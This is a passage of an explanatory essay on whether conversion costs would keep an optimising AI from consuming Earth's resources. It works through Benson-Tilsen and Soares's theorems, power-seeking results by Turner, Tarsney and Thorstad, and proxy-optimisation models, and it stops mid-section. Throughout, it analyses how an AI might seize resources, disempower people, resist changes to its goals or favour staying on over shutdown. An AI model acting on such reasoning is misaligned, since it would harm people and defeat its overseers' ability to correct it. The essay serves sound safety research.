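# Whether the cost of converting resources makes some outcomes cheaper for optimising AI agents

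## What makes an outcome cheap or expensive for an optimiser

An AI that acts in the physical world needs resources. To build computers, for example, it needs metal, silicon, electricity and labour, which it finds in other forms, such as ore, sand, sunlight and people's working time. Converting them takes energy and time, and often carries some risk. For about two decades, AI safety researchers have asked what a very powerful system would do to the world if it pursued the wrong goal. The answer depends partly on how hard different resources are to convert, because a system that takes this into account will not treat all matter alike.

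The discussion goes back to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People still quote this as a short statement of the danger. It comes from a passage about molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical ability to build things atom by atom. The AI in that passage can already rearrange all the matter in the solar system as its goal requires. Conversion takes it almost no resources, so it hardly matters which atoms it uses first. The case is harder for an AI that must use significant resources for each rearrangement.

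The obvious reply is that AI agents can get atoms more easily from sources other than us. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, attribute one version of this reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, reports that another version is common among "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster. They argue that a superintelligence will not bother with the Earth because the solar system is big. Yudkowsky answers that a man's great wealth is no reason to expect even a tiny gift from him. The economics writer Noah Smith bases a policy on the same idea, treating how hard resources are to get as something people can change. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's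 *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) reprints, he proposes speeding up the development of outer space, which is much less hostile to robots and computers than to people, so that people and machines compete less for scarce resources.

The reply sounds like ordinary economics, and some of it is right. Seeing which part is right takes a few definitions.

### The terms

An *optimiser* is a system that picks the available actions that score highest on its target. Its *target* is whatever it scores outcomes by, whether or not its makers intended it. A satellite navigation program is a simple optimiser. It compares routes and picks the fastest, so its target is travel time. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, similarly describes advanced AI as a system that looks ahead and takes the actions it predicts are most likely to meet its goals.

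The navigation program is *misaligned* if its target differs from what the driver wants, for instance if he is towing a caravan and would rather lose ten minutes than take a single-track lane. It is *indifferent* to the scenery, since it gives every view the same score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define indifference exactly, using a constant function, so nothing that happens in the region in question changes the score.

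Something is *instrumental* if the optimiser wants it only as a means to the target. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of silage (fermented grass). People do not eat silage, but they make a great deal of it to feed the cattle they eat.

*Conversion cost* is the energy, material, time and risk that an optimiser spends in turning a resource from its present form into one that serves the target. To heat a house with a fallen tree, a household has to saw, haul, split and dry the wood, and someone may get hurt doing it. The *net yield* is what remains after subtracting the conversion cost. If winching a tree out of a ravine takes more energy than burning the wood would provide, the net yield is negative.

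*Opportunity cost* is what the optimiser gives up by not using a resource, or by using it for one thing and not another. Burning a log means giving up the table it could have become, and leaving it to rot means giving up its heat as well. Opportunity cost matters most for things that already serve the target. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the field's stock example of an AI that maximises the number of paperclips. The AI would not necessarily tear apart a working paperclip factory for its materials, at least until the factory had made all the paperclips it was going to make. The factory's steel may be as easy to melt as any other steel, but it is more expensive to use because the AI would lose the paperclips the factory could still make.

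These costs come in different units, and an optimiser can compare a joule with a day or a one per cent risk of failure only by how much each changes its score. Two optimisers with different targets may therefore value the same lump of ore differently.

### Why almost any target calls for resources

The atoms remark assumes that an AI would have some use for more atoms, whatever its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that all computation and physical action need space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), so having more of them helps with almost any goal. His later paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. More computing power would help it, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks would be useful to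 the robot even though its goal involves neither. It would also have reason to get the resources early, because it could then use them for longer and keep rivals from taking them.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, generalised this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He extends the claim even to an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count, and then to check the check. Each test adds less than the one before, but the AI continues as long as it has no better use for its effort.

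Cost is already part of the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom writes that agents "may often find it not cost-effective" to seek more resources if they lack the technology to get them inexpensively or to turn generic matter into useful infrastructure. Arbital adds that convergence is a default with exceptions. For example, engineers might build an AI with a bounded task and a penalty for side effects, which would then use few resources. Similarly, an owner who prizes a particular oak will not cut it down for timber, even if most other owners would.

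### Three sources

Suppose an optimiser can reach three sources of material, A, B and C. Each yields 100 units of whatever the optimiser needs for its target. Converting A uses up 10 of those units, converting B uses 60, and converting C uses 120. More units always mean a higher score, and the optimiser is indifferent to the sources themselves. Using one source does not affect the others, and there is enough time to convert all three.

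| Source | Yield | Cost | Net yield | Cost after halving | Net yield after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| B | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| C | 100 | 120 | −20 | 60 | 40 |

The optimiser uses A and gains 90. B costs six times as much to convert as A, but the optimiser still uses it because it raises the total to 130. Using C as well would lower the total to 110, so the optimiser leaves it alone. If better technology halves every cost, C adds 40 and the optimiser uses all three, for a total of 205.

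An optimiser uses a resource if its net yield is positive and leaves it alone if its net yield is negative. The net yield is *y* − *c* − *o*, where *y* is the yield, *c* is the conversion cost and *o* is whatever the resource already contributes to the target where it stands. The yields of other resources do not affect this decision, so an optimiser will use a resource with a positive net yield even if a better one exists elsewhere.

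In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responds to the suggestion that an AI would mine asteroids instead of harvesting life on Earth. He argues that an indifferent AI can harvest energy from both the sun and living things, so the relevant question is whether living things hold more energy than it takes to extract it, not whether they hold more than the sun. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion from a formal model, in which the test is whether a plan in some region returns the resources it borrows and adds new ones (a "cheap lunch").

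The asteroid reply probably seems natural because in many everyday choices, taking the better option does rule out the worse one. In Arbital's example, a traveller who could reach San Francisco on a $20,000 ticket or a $400 one buys the $400 ticket and has no use for the other, since she can only sit in one seat. Matter and energy are different as long as the optimiser can do better on its target by using more of them. If the optimiser in the earlier example needed only 80 units, A would cover the need and B would stay where it is. So the reply is sound for a target that some limited amount can satisfy, but Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips suggests that such a target is harder to write down than it looks.

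The rule also holds only if the agent is exactly indifferent. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Soares's post that the gain from killing people is such a small share of the total that even a faint preference about them, either way, would outweigh it. Much of the debate over human survival is about this point.

Better technology can make a resource worth converting. Bostrom describes it, at its simplest, as a more efficient way of turning given inputs into valued outputs, and the costs of obtaining it and learning to use it also count. Halving the costs in the example is worth 75 units, the difference between 205 and 130. An optimiser with only these three sources would therefore spend 50 units to develop the method but not 80, and if the method cost 80, it would leave C in the ground. With three thousand such sources it would spend either amount, because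 it develops the method once and saves on every source. Soares argues that a big reason people have not taken cows apart for spare parts is that nobody can yet reassemble the parts into something more useful than a cow.

### When the optimiser cannot do everything at once

The order of conversion matters if the optimiser can convert only one source a year and benefits from having units sooner. It then converts A in the first year and B in the second, because starting with B would delay 50 units by a year.

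With this limit in place, better sources elsewhere do give B some protection, because using B this year means giving up a source like A. If there are a thousand sources like A, the optimiser won't get to B for a thousand years. But an optimiser can use what it gains to build more capacity. If it converts one source in the first year and its capacity doubles every year, it will have converted 1,023 sources by the end of the tenth year, and it will reach B during that year. Bostrom's example is the self-reproducing space probe, where an AI only has to build and launch one successful probe and the copies do the rest. How long B stays safe depends much more on how fast capacity grows than on how much other material there is.

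An optimiser does not always use the richest source first. When something is limited, it compares sources by net yield per unit of whatever is scarce. If A is far away and occupies the machinery for a year, while B is nearby and takes a month, A brings in 7.5 units a month and B brings in 40, so the optimiser starts with B. This is roughly why mining companies dig iron ore in Australia even though the asteroid belt holds far more metal. An AI that starts out on Earth may also do better with nearby sources at first, then with distant ones once it has industry in space. The claim that "other atoms are easier to get" could therefore change from false to true within a decade or so.

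Real deposits also become harder to mine as they run down. Omohundro states a "resource balance principle" for the parts of an AI system: the system does better by shifting resources to the parts that would gain more from them, until the marginal gains are equal. By the same reasoning, an optimiser with several deposits spreads its machines so that the next hour of digging yields as much at one as at another, which usually means working several at once. It stops digging at each deposit when extracting the next tonne would use more resources than it yields, and leaves the rest in the ground.

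### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about conversion cost make at least three different claims, and support for one is often not support for the others.

Costs determine the order in which an optimiser uses resources, provided there is some limit on its speed or starting stock. Nearly any real system has both limits. Being late in the order delays a resource's use.

A much stronger claim is that some things will never be used because of the resources needed to convert them. This would be true of source C only if using it took more resources than it yielded under every method the optimiser will ever find worth developing. In the example, one round of improvement was enough to bring C into use, so the claim holds only if physics or something else sets a lower limit on the resources that conversion takes. The asteroid reply usually moves from the claim about order to this stronger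 one without establishing such a limit. Even things that go unused may not be safe. Soares notes that an AI that wrapped the sun in collectors would freeze the Earth's living things without using any of their atoms.

The remaining claim is that costs decide which version of its target an optimiser makes. If the target counts paperclips regardless of size, the cheapest way to score highly is to make a vast number of very small ones. Smith's suggestion of letting a fairly smart AI modify its own target, so that it becomes a "harmless stoner", relies on the same mechanism, because changing the score would be cheaper than changing the world. Omohundro gives the main objection, which is that an AI judges such a change by its current target. A chess robot would resist an edit that made it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. He does allow exceptions, such as a system so poor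 that it accepts payment for altering its goals. Bostrom adds that an agent may delete part of its target if the cost of storing that part outweighs how much it is ever likely to matter. The cheapest version of a target can be bad for people even when the target includes them. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like human beings, but he does not count it as survival if the AI then builds an optimised facsimile of them.

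Formal models, physical calculations and economic reasoning are mostly evidence about the order in which an optimiser uses resources and which resources it leaves unused. Experiments and incidents with present AI agents are mostly evidence about which version of a target an optimiser makes. Estimates of human survival draw on all of this evidence and a good deal of judgement.

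## Formal models of when an AI uses up what it does not care about

The rule that an optimiser converts whatever has a positive net yield came from an example with three sources and invented numbers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares looked for a proof that would cover any agent that picks the best plan available to it, whatever its goal. They model an AI that is indifferent to the region where people live.

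Benson-Tilsen and Soares try to prove what resources an agent much cleverer than they are will end up taking, without predicting how it will take them. They compare this to playing against a strong chess program, where the opponent cannot predict the program's next move but can confidently predict who will win.

### The model

The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At each time step the agent takes one action in every region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. Before acting, the agent assigns part of a pool of resources to each region, and the actions it can take there depend on what it has assigned. It then gets back whatever remains, plus any new resources the actions produced. It can always halt, which takes no resources.

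Almost anything can be a resource, including energy, metal, machines and techniques. Techniques count because some actions are available only to an agent that has the right one. The model can also represent space travel, by giving actions in a distant region no effect until the agent has obtained and used up the resources the journey requires.

The agent's score is the sum of its scores for the regions, *U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ), and depends only on the final state. The agent follows a plan with the highest possible score. If it is indifferent to region *i*, *U*ᵢ is constant, so the region can raise the agent's score only by supplying resources to use elsewhere.

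Suppose an AI has two regions, a factory and a forest, and owns a handsaw. It scores one point for every paperclip in the factory at the end, and nothing in the forest affects its score. Walking through the forest is a *null action* because the AI comes out with nothing new. If it fells a tree, it goes in with the saw and comes out with the saw and a log, so that is a *non-null action*.

A plan for a region is a cheap lunch if every action in it returns all the resources it took and at least one action brings in something new. Felling trees with the saw is a cheap lunch. Gathering fallen branches by hand is a *free lunch*, which is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it borrows only resources that the other plan does not need at the time. If the factory needs the saw all day, felling trees is not compatible with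 running the factory.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the "cheap lunch" with solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. But their definition requires every single action to return what it took, so a solar panel qualifies only if one time step is long enough both to build it and to recover the energy. Most real projects use resources first and return them later, so the theorems cover fewer of them than the illustration suggests.

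### Three theorems

All three theorems rely on a swap. If a plan has only null actions in the forest, and a compatible cheap lunch exists there, the cheap lunch can replace those actions. The factory loses nothing, because the old actions produced nothing for it and the new ones borrow only idle things and return them. The forest ends up in a different state, but the AI scores every state of the forest equally. The new plan is therefore feasible and scores exactly as much as the old one.

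If the old plan was optimal, the new one is too. At least one optimal plan therefore has a non-null action in the forest, which is Theorem 1. If the cheap lunch is a free lunch, this holds whatever the AI wants from its other regions, because a free lunch borrows no resources from them and so is compatible with every plan. But there may also be an optimal plan that leaves the forest alone, and the model does not determine which of the two the AI follows.

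Theorem 2 removes the tie by adding the condition that the resources are useful. Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach in the other regions with nothing from region *i*. Suppose a better plan *b* exists for those regions, so that *U*(*b*) > *u*, and a compatible cheap lunch in region *i* supplies the extra resources *b* needs in time for *b* to use them. Then every optimal plan has a non-null action in region *i*. Region *i* contributes a constant score *uᵢ*, so the cheap lunch and *b* together score *U*(*b*) + *uᵢ*, while a plan with only null actions in the region scores at most *u* + *uᵢ*. For example, if the factory has enough fuel of its own for 1,000 paperclips and could make 1,050 with timber from the forest, no plan that leaves the forest alone is optimal, because it makes at most 1,000.

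Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about the region to a limited extent. Let *Δ* be the difference between the highest and lowest scores that the region's state can contribute. If *U*(*b*) > *u* + *Δ*, every optimal plan still has a non-null action there, because the agent gains more elsewhere than it could lose in the region. If the state of the forest can change the score by up to 30 points, the AI acts there to gain the 50 extra paperclips. If it can change the score by up to 80 points, the theorem no longer applies, but the AI would still take the timber if thinning out the trees lost it only 20 of those 80 points.

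Paul Christiano objects that even a faint preference about people would outweigh what an AI gains by killing them. This is a claim about the sizes of *Δ* and *U*(*b*) − *u*, which the theorem does not specify.

A non-null action can also be very small, such as taking one log or buying one from a forester. The theorems therefore rule out an agent that gets nothing from the region, but they do not show that an agent would strip it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a worked example to address that stronger claim.

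### The Bit Universe

In the Bit Universe, each region consists of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent may burn one bit per region. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. The agent may also flip one bit per region from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which uses one unit of energy. The agent scores a region's weight for every 1 in that region at the end.

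Let region *h* have *m* bits and a weight of zero, and let the other regions have positive weights. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if the other regions start with at least *m* zeros in total, every optimal plan burns all the bits in *h*, or all but one. Suppose a plan leaves at least two bits in *h* unburned. If a zero remains outside *h*, the agent could burn one of the unburned bits and use the energy to flip that zero to 1. If no zero remains outside *h*, the agent must have burned at least one bit there, because burning at most *m* − 2 bits in *h* could not have supplied enough energy to flip *m* zeros. The agent could have kept that outside bit and burned one of the unburned bits in *h* instead. If the outside bit was a zero, the agent could have burned a second bit in *h* to flip it to 1. In both cases the score goes up, so the original plan was not optimal.

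For example, suppose *h* and two other regions have ten bits each, and every 1 outside *h* is worth one point. The two other regions start with 14 zeros and 6 ones. Without *h*, the agent can score at most 13, by burning seven of the zeros to flip the other seven. With ten units of energy from *h*, it can flip ten zeros, then burn two of the remaining four to flip the other two, for a score of 18. The energy from *h* adds half a point per unit, because without it the agent has to burn one zero for every zero it flips.

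The agent also considers how much each bit already adds to its score. Suppose only three bits are left: a 1 in a region with weight 1, a 0 in a region with weight 2 and a 0 in a region with weight 3. The agent burns the 0 with weight 2 to flip the 0 with weight 3, and scores 4. If it burned the 1 instead, it would score only 3, even though that bit is in the least valuable region. The same opportunity cost gives an agent that wants paperclips a reason not to use up a working paperclip factory.

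Giving *h* a positive weight does not make it safe for the people who live there. With a positive weight, an optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in *h* and burns the other bits or sets them to 1. People in *h* who want alternating zeros and ones do not get them at any weight. At a low weight the agent burns their region for energy, and at a higher weight it rewrites more of the region to suit its own target.

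### Putting a price on burning

Burning a bit costs nothing in the Bit Universe, so every region offers a free lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave it at that, and the two costs that follow are an addition to their model. Say that the agent uses up *k* units of energy for every bit it burns in *h*, and that it has to spend *F* units before it can do anything there at all. If it burns all *m* bits, it nets *m*(1 − *k*) − *F*. Entering the region is worthwhile only if *m*(1 − *k*) > *F*. (Even then, a very small surplus may go to waste, because a flip takes a whole unit.)

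| Bits in the region (*m*) | Cost per bit (*k*) | Entry cost (*F*) | Net energy | Worth entering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.3 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.6 | 5 | −1 | No |
| 20 | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 0 | −100,000 | No |

An entry cost, *F*, protects only small regions. If the cost per bit, *k*, is below the yield of 1, an agent gains from converting any region larger than *F*/(1 − *k*) bits. That threshold is 12.5 bits if *k* is 0.6 and *F* is 5. Regions of every size are protected only if the cost per bit is at least as high as the yield.

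Entry costs also tend to make the outcome all or nothing. Suppose burning the ten bits in *h* takes 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.0 units, so that together they can yield a surplus of 4.5. If the entry cost is 5, the agent leaves all ten alone. If it is 2, the agent burns nine of them and leaves only the one that would yield no surplus.

This bears on the suggestion that an AI would mine asteroids instead. An AI built on Earth starts with its computers and power supply already in the region where people live. It has therefore incurred most of the entry cost for the Earth (unless this includes overcoming people's resistance), but none of it for the asteroid belt.

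The theorems appear in the paper under the heading "Inexpensive Resources are Consumed", and the word "inexpensive" is essential because each theorem assumes that the region contains a cheap lunch. In the extended Bit Universe, burning bits with no entry cost is a cheap lunch if *k* is below 1. If *k* is 1 or more, there is no cheap lunch and the theorems do not apply. Determining whether the Earth contains a cheap lunch for an advanced AI would require physics and engineering rather than a theorem of this kind.

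### What someone who expects to be left alone has to prove

Frank Tipler claims that resources are too abundant for powerful agents to compete with people over them. In this model, that means *u* is very high, because an agent with access to many rich regions can reach an enormous score without touching the one where people live. But Theorem 2 applies even when *u* is high, provided only that the resources in the remaining region would raise the score further.

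Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that space may be a better place for cooling computers and collecting sunlight. But they conclude that anyone who expects an indifferent superintelligence to leave people alone has to show that stripping the Earth, as well as using space, would use more resources than it yielded. They think this is difficult to support, because the biosphere is rich in energy and people have had little trouble getting a surplus out of it.

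People live off a surplus, which is good evidence that some of the Earth's resources, such as the topsoil they farm, yield more than it takes to exploit them. It is weaker evidence about the rest, such as the mantle, which no one has ever mined.

Tipler's argument would be stronger for an agent that can run out of uses for energy. Suppose the regions that matter to the agent contain only four zeros, so it can use only four units of energy, and it can burn a million worthless bits elsewhere. Plans that burn *h* then score the same as plans that do not, which is the tie in Theorem 1. The tie would remain even if burning bits in *h* took slightly more energy, because the agent has energy to spare and leftover energy does not raise its score. The safety of the people in *h* would depend on how the agent happens to choose between equally good plans.

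An agent of this sort is not easy to build on purpose either. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon proposed agents that accept any plan above a certain threshold instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that such agents would be safe, because one reliable way to pass the threshold is to build another powerful agent that pursues the goal without limit.

### What the agent in the model gets for free

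The agent in the model considers every feasible plan and knows what each would lead to, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit makes it more or less omniscient. Their results are relevant to what a less capable agent would do if it learned how to gain resources from a region, but they don't show when it would learn this. A real agent has to search for a way to do so, and the search uses resources before the agent gains any from the region.

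*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case in which an agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two end states, or right, where there are three. Two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. An agent with perfect knowledge has more options on the right, but one that learns by trial and error will in practice never find those two actions, so it has more options on the left.

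The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so it never breaks down and needs no spare parts and no one to repair it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this separation unsatisfactory but offer only crude ways around it, such as a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions once certain regions enter certain states. If the agent's parts come from the region where people live, emptying that region means giving up future parts, a loss the basic model leaves out.

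The model also puts no penalty on waiting. Only the final state counts, so the model helps predict whether an agent ever uses a resource, but hardly at all the order in which it uses them. Some cheap lunches would stop being attractive if the agent valued time. Suppose a project takes 100 units of energy now and returns 120 in ten years. The agent in the model accepts the project if it can use the extra 20. An agent that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year turns it down, because 120 units in ten years are worth about 74 to it today. Discounting protects resources that are slow to yield a return, but it also gives an agent a reason to start with whatever is close by.

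The regions in the model affect each other only through the pool of resources, so in the model nothing the agent does in space can harm the Earth unless it also acts on the Earth. This understates the danger to the Earth, because an AI that wraps the sun in collectors, as in Soares's example, would freeze the Earth without acting there.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney objects more generally that a proof relying on separate regions and specific rules for how resources move between them can give only limited support to a thesis as broad as instrumental convergence.

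### How many targets call for more resources?

Apart from cost, Theorem 2 also requires that the resources improve the agent's score. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that resources would do so for almost any target. Turner and colleagues tried to prove something similar by counting targets.

They use the standard model of reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a system learns from rewards. An agent moves between states, each of which carries a reward, and tries to collect as much as it can, usually counting later rewards for less. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible ways of assigning rewards, of how well the agent could do from there. In symbols,

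POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *V*\*(*s*) is the most the agent can collect starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already, and *γ* is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2, which is the average of one such number. If the agent can choose between two places to stay, the power is 2/3, the average of the better of two. With three places it approaches 3/4 for a very patient agent.

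Their main argument is again a swap. Suppose an agent can go left to one resting place or right to two. Take any assignment of rewards for which left is better, and exchange the reward on the left with one of those on the right. Now right is better. Every assignment that favours left has a partner that favours right, so the side with more options can never lose the count. If shutting the agent down is a dead end and staying on leads to many places, it follows that most reward functions favour staying on. (Random events in the environment can spoil the symmetry that the argument needs.)

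Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that trained systems are rarely optimal.

Their paper also includes a case in which an agent usually does better by choosing the option with less power. The agent can move to a junction from which it can reach all three end states, or to one from which it can reach only two of them. The first junction has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But with random rewards, the agent does better going to the second junction two times out of three, because the best end state is usually one it can reach from there, and going through the first junction would take an extra step.

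David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that counts like these predict much. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he concentrates on Turner and colleagues and presses three challenges. He points out that an agent might avoid shutdown without setting out to disempower people, for example because it wants to save whales.

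His next challenge is a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same counting argument most agents should go there. If they would, there is an easy way to make AI safe. But if they would not, because they regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do.

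Thorstad also asks why it should matter what an agent would do if the values it assigns to outcomes were swapped around. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could rob, blackmail or murder her instead, and most ways of rearranging the values he assigns to these outcomes would favour a crime. That does not make him likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing rather than being drawn at random from the possible arrangements.

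These objections are strong against drawing conclusions about most actual AI systems from most possible targets. They are weaker against Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose theorems concern what one agent with one target would do. Their Theorem 2 requires that the agent be indifferent to the region and have a use for what is in it. A count of targets is evidence only about how often those conditions would be met.

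### When power has a price

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which new options do an agent no harm. If the agent keeps all its present plans, at the same value and at no added cost, and gains some new ones, the best value it can attain does not fall. It rises only if a new plan is better than all the present ones.

They also note that acquiring resources in practice can take time, change the environment or provoke a response, in which case the result no longer applies. Suppose an agent has a plan worth 100 and gives up 10 to gain access to one worth 108. The new plan would leave it with 98 and the old one with 90, so it is worse off either way.

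The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, considers results about cost-free power uninteresting because the ability to pursue one's goals at no cost is obviously useful. Tarsney thinks more can be said. He represents an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of final outcomes with their probabilities. He then assumes that nobody knows anything about the agent's goals except that it prefers some outcomes to others, and he compares four definitions of when one position gives more power than another.

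| Definition | A gives more power than B if | An agent with a random target picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | More often than B |
| Interiority | A extends what B offers in every direction | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after some outcomes trade places | At least as often as B |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after some outcomes trade places | More often than B |

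A resource that helps with any goal, such as money, comes closest to interiority, although Tarsney warns that this requires considerable idealisation. Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so they rarely meet the stricter definitions.

A random agent will even take some risk to gain power in the sense of interiority. Let *a* be the score that the agent expects with the extra power, *b* its expected score without it, and *l* its score if the attempt fails. The attempt is worthwhile if the probability of failure is below (*a* − *b*)/(*a* − *l*). If *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.6 and *l* is 0, the agent accepts a risk of up to one in three. If *b* is 0.89, it accepts a risk of only about 1 per cent. Tarsney proves that *a* is greater than *b*, so the agent will accept some risk, but how much depends on what it wants and how well it is already doing.

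This gives a version of Tipler's argument that works. An agent that expects to do very well anyway will not give up or gamble much to get more, though abundance does not stop an indifferent agent from taking what it can get easily and safely. Tarsney makes a similar point about nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would accept large sacrifices or risks to get it if they would otherwise have little influence, but not if their prospects without it were already very good. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of rather little use for predicting what AI agents will do in a world of many strong competitors, where none can hope for that much power and seeking it is dangerous.

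He also proves that no ranking of options by power can both cover every choice and predict what a random agent tends to do. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one prefers the first option, which gives it an expected score of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. We therefore can't tell which option is more valuable to an agent without knowing its goal.

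Thorstad thinks that arguments for catastrophe leave out how much an agent would sacrifice. He accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, he argues, one has to show that AI systems would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to get it. In the terms of Theorem 3, Thorstad's *Δ* is larger than anything he could gain by robbing the bank.

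Thorstad has less evidence on whether an AI system's *Δ* would be that large. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But GPT-4o gave up nothing by refusing, so the exchange is little evidence of what an AI would do if it had to give something up to spare people.

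## Formal models of what a limited budget does to things the target leaves out

In the previous section's models, agents take resources from a separate region they do not care about. But the things a target leaves out often use the same budget as the things it rewards. A school, for example, has a fixed number of teaching hours. If its only target is test scores, it can raise them by moving hours from music to test practice, even if nobody there dislikes music.

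A *proxy* is a target that tracks only some of the things people value, as test scores do for a good education. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens to everything else when an AI optimises a proxy with limited resources. They compare this to the principal–agent problem in economics, where one party acts on behalf of another but has different aims. For example, an employer who pays only for what she can measure may get more of that and less of everything else she wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also compares proxy optimisation to the principal–agent problem.

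### The model

In this model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about, and people always prefer more of a feature to less. Each feature has a lower bound. A cost function gives the resources each state uses. It rises whenever any feature rises, and it cannot exceed a fixed budget. A robot gradually changes the world to raise a proxy that depends on only some of the features, and continues until the proxy can go no higher.

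Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and want to maximise the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality. If it maximises the sum of those two and no feature can go below zero, it ends with 7.07 on each of them and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, the overall value rises at first, levels off, then drops quickly and eventually falls below where it started, whichever pair of features the designers choose.

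Sven Neth, a philosopher, gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two features, say happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). The true value of a state is *x* + *y*, neither feature can go below zero, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Each further unit of a feature takes twice as much of the budget as the one before, so going from 0 to 1 takes one unit of budget and going from 3 to 4 takes eight. In the best state within the budget, *x* and *y* are both about 3.32, and the true value is 6.64. If beauty is too hard to measure and the optimiser maximises happiness alone, it ends with *x* at 4.25 and *y* at 0.

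### Why the features left out go to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the same thing happens to every feature the proxy leaves out, provided the robot settles on a final state and the proxy always rises with the features it includes. The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose the robot has settled on a state in which some unmentioned feature is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower that feature slightly. The proxy does not depend on it, so the proxy score stays the same. The cost falls, because the cost function rises with every feature.
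3. Spend the saving on a feature that the proxy includes. The cost function has no jumps, so some increase is always small enough to afford.
4. The new state is affordable and has a higher proxy score. The robot therefore had not reached the highest score after all, which contradicts the first step.

An optimiser will give up something its target leaves out for any gain in the target, however small. In Neth's example, suppose the optimiser has used its whole budget to reach 4.17 units of happiness (*x*) and 1 unit of beauty (*y*). By giving up that unit of beauty, it can add 0.08 units of happiness. Someone who valued the two equally would not make that trade, but the optimiser would, because it gives beauty no weight.

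*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a similar argument, in words, about human survival. The supply of energy is finite, so a misaligned AI that decides who gets it and always has a use for more would eventually leave people with none. This argument also relies on step 2, because cutting people off has to save the AI more energy than it takes.

### When this is bad for people

Reducing a feature to its minimum need not be a disaster. Neth gives an example in which the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and people value *y* twice as much as *x*. The best state has no *x*, so an optimiser told to maximise *y* does what people want.

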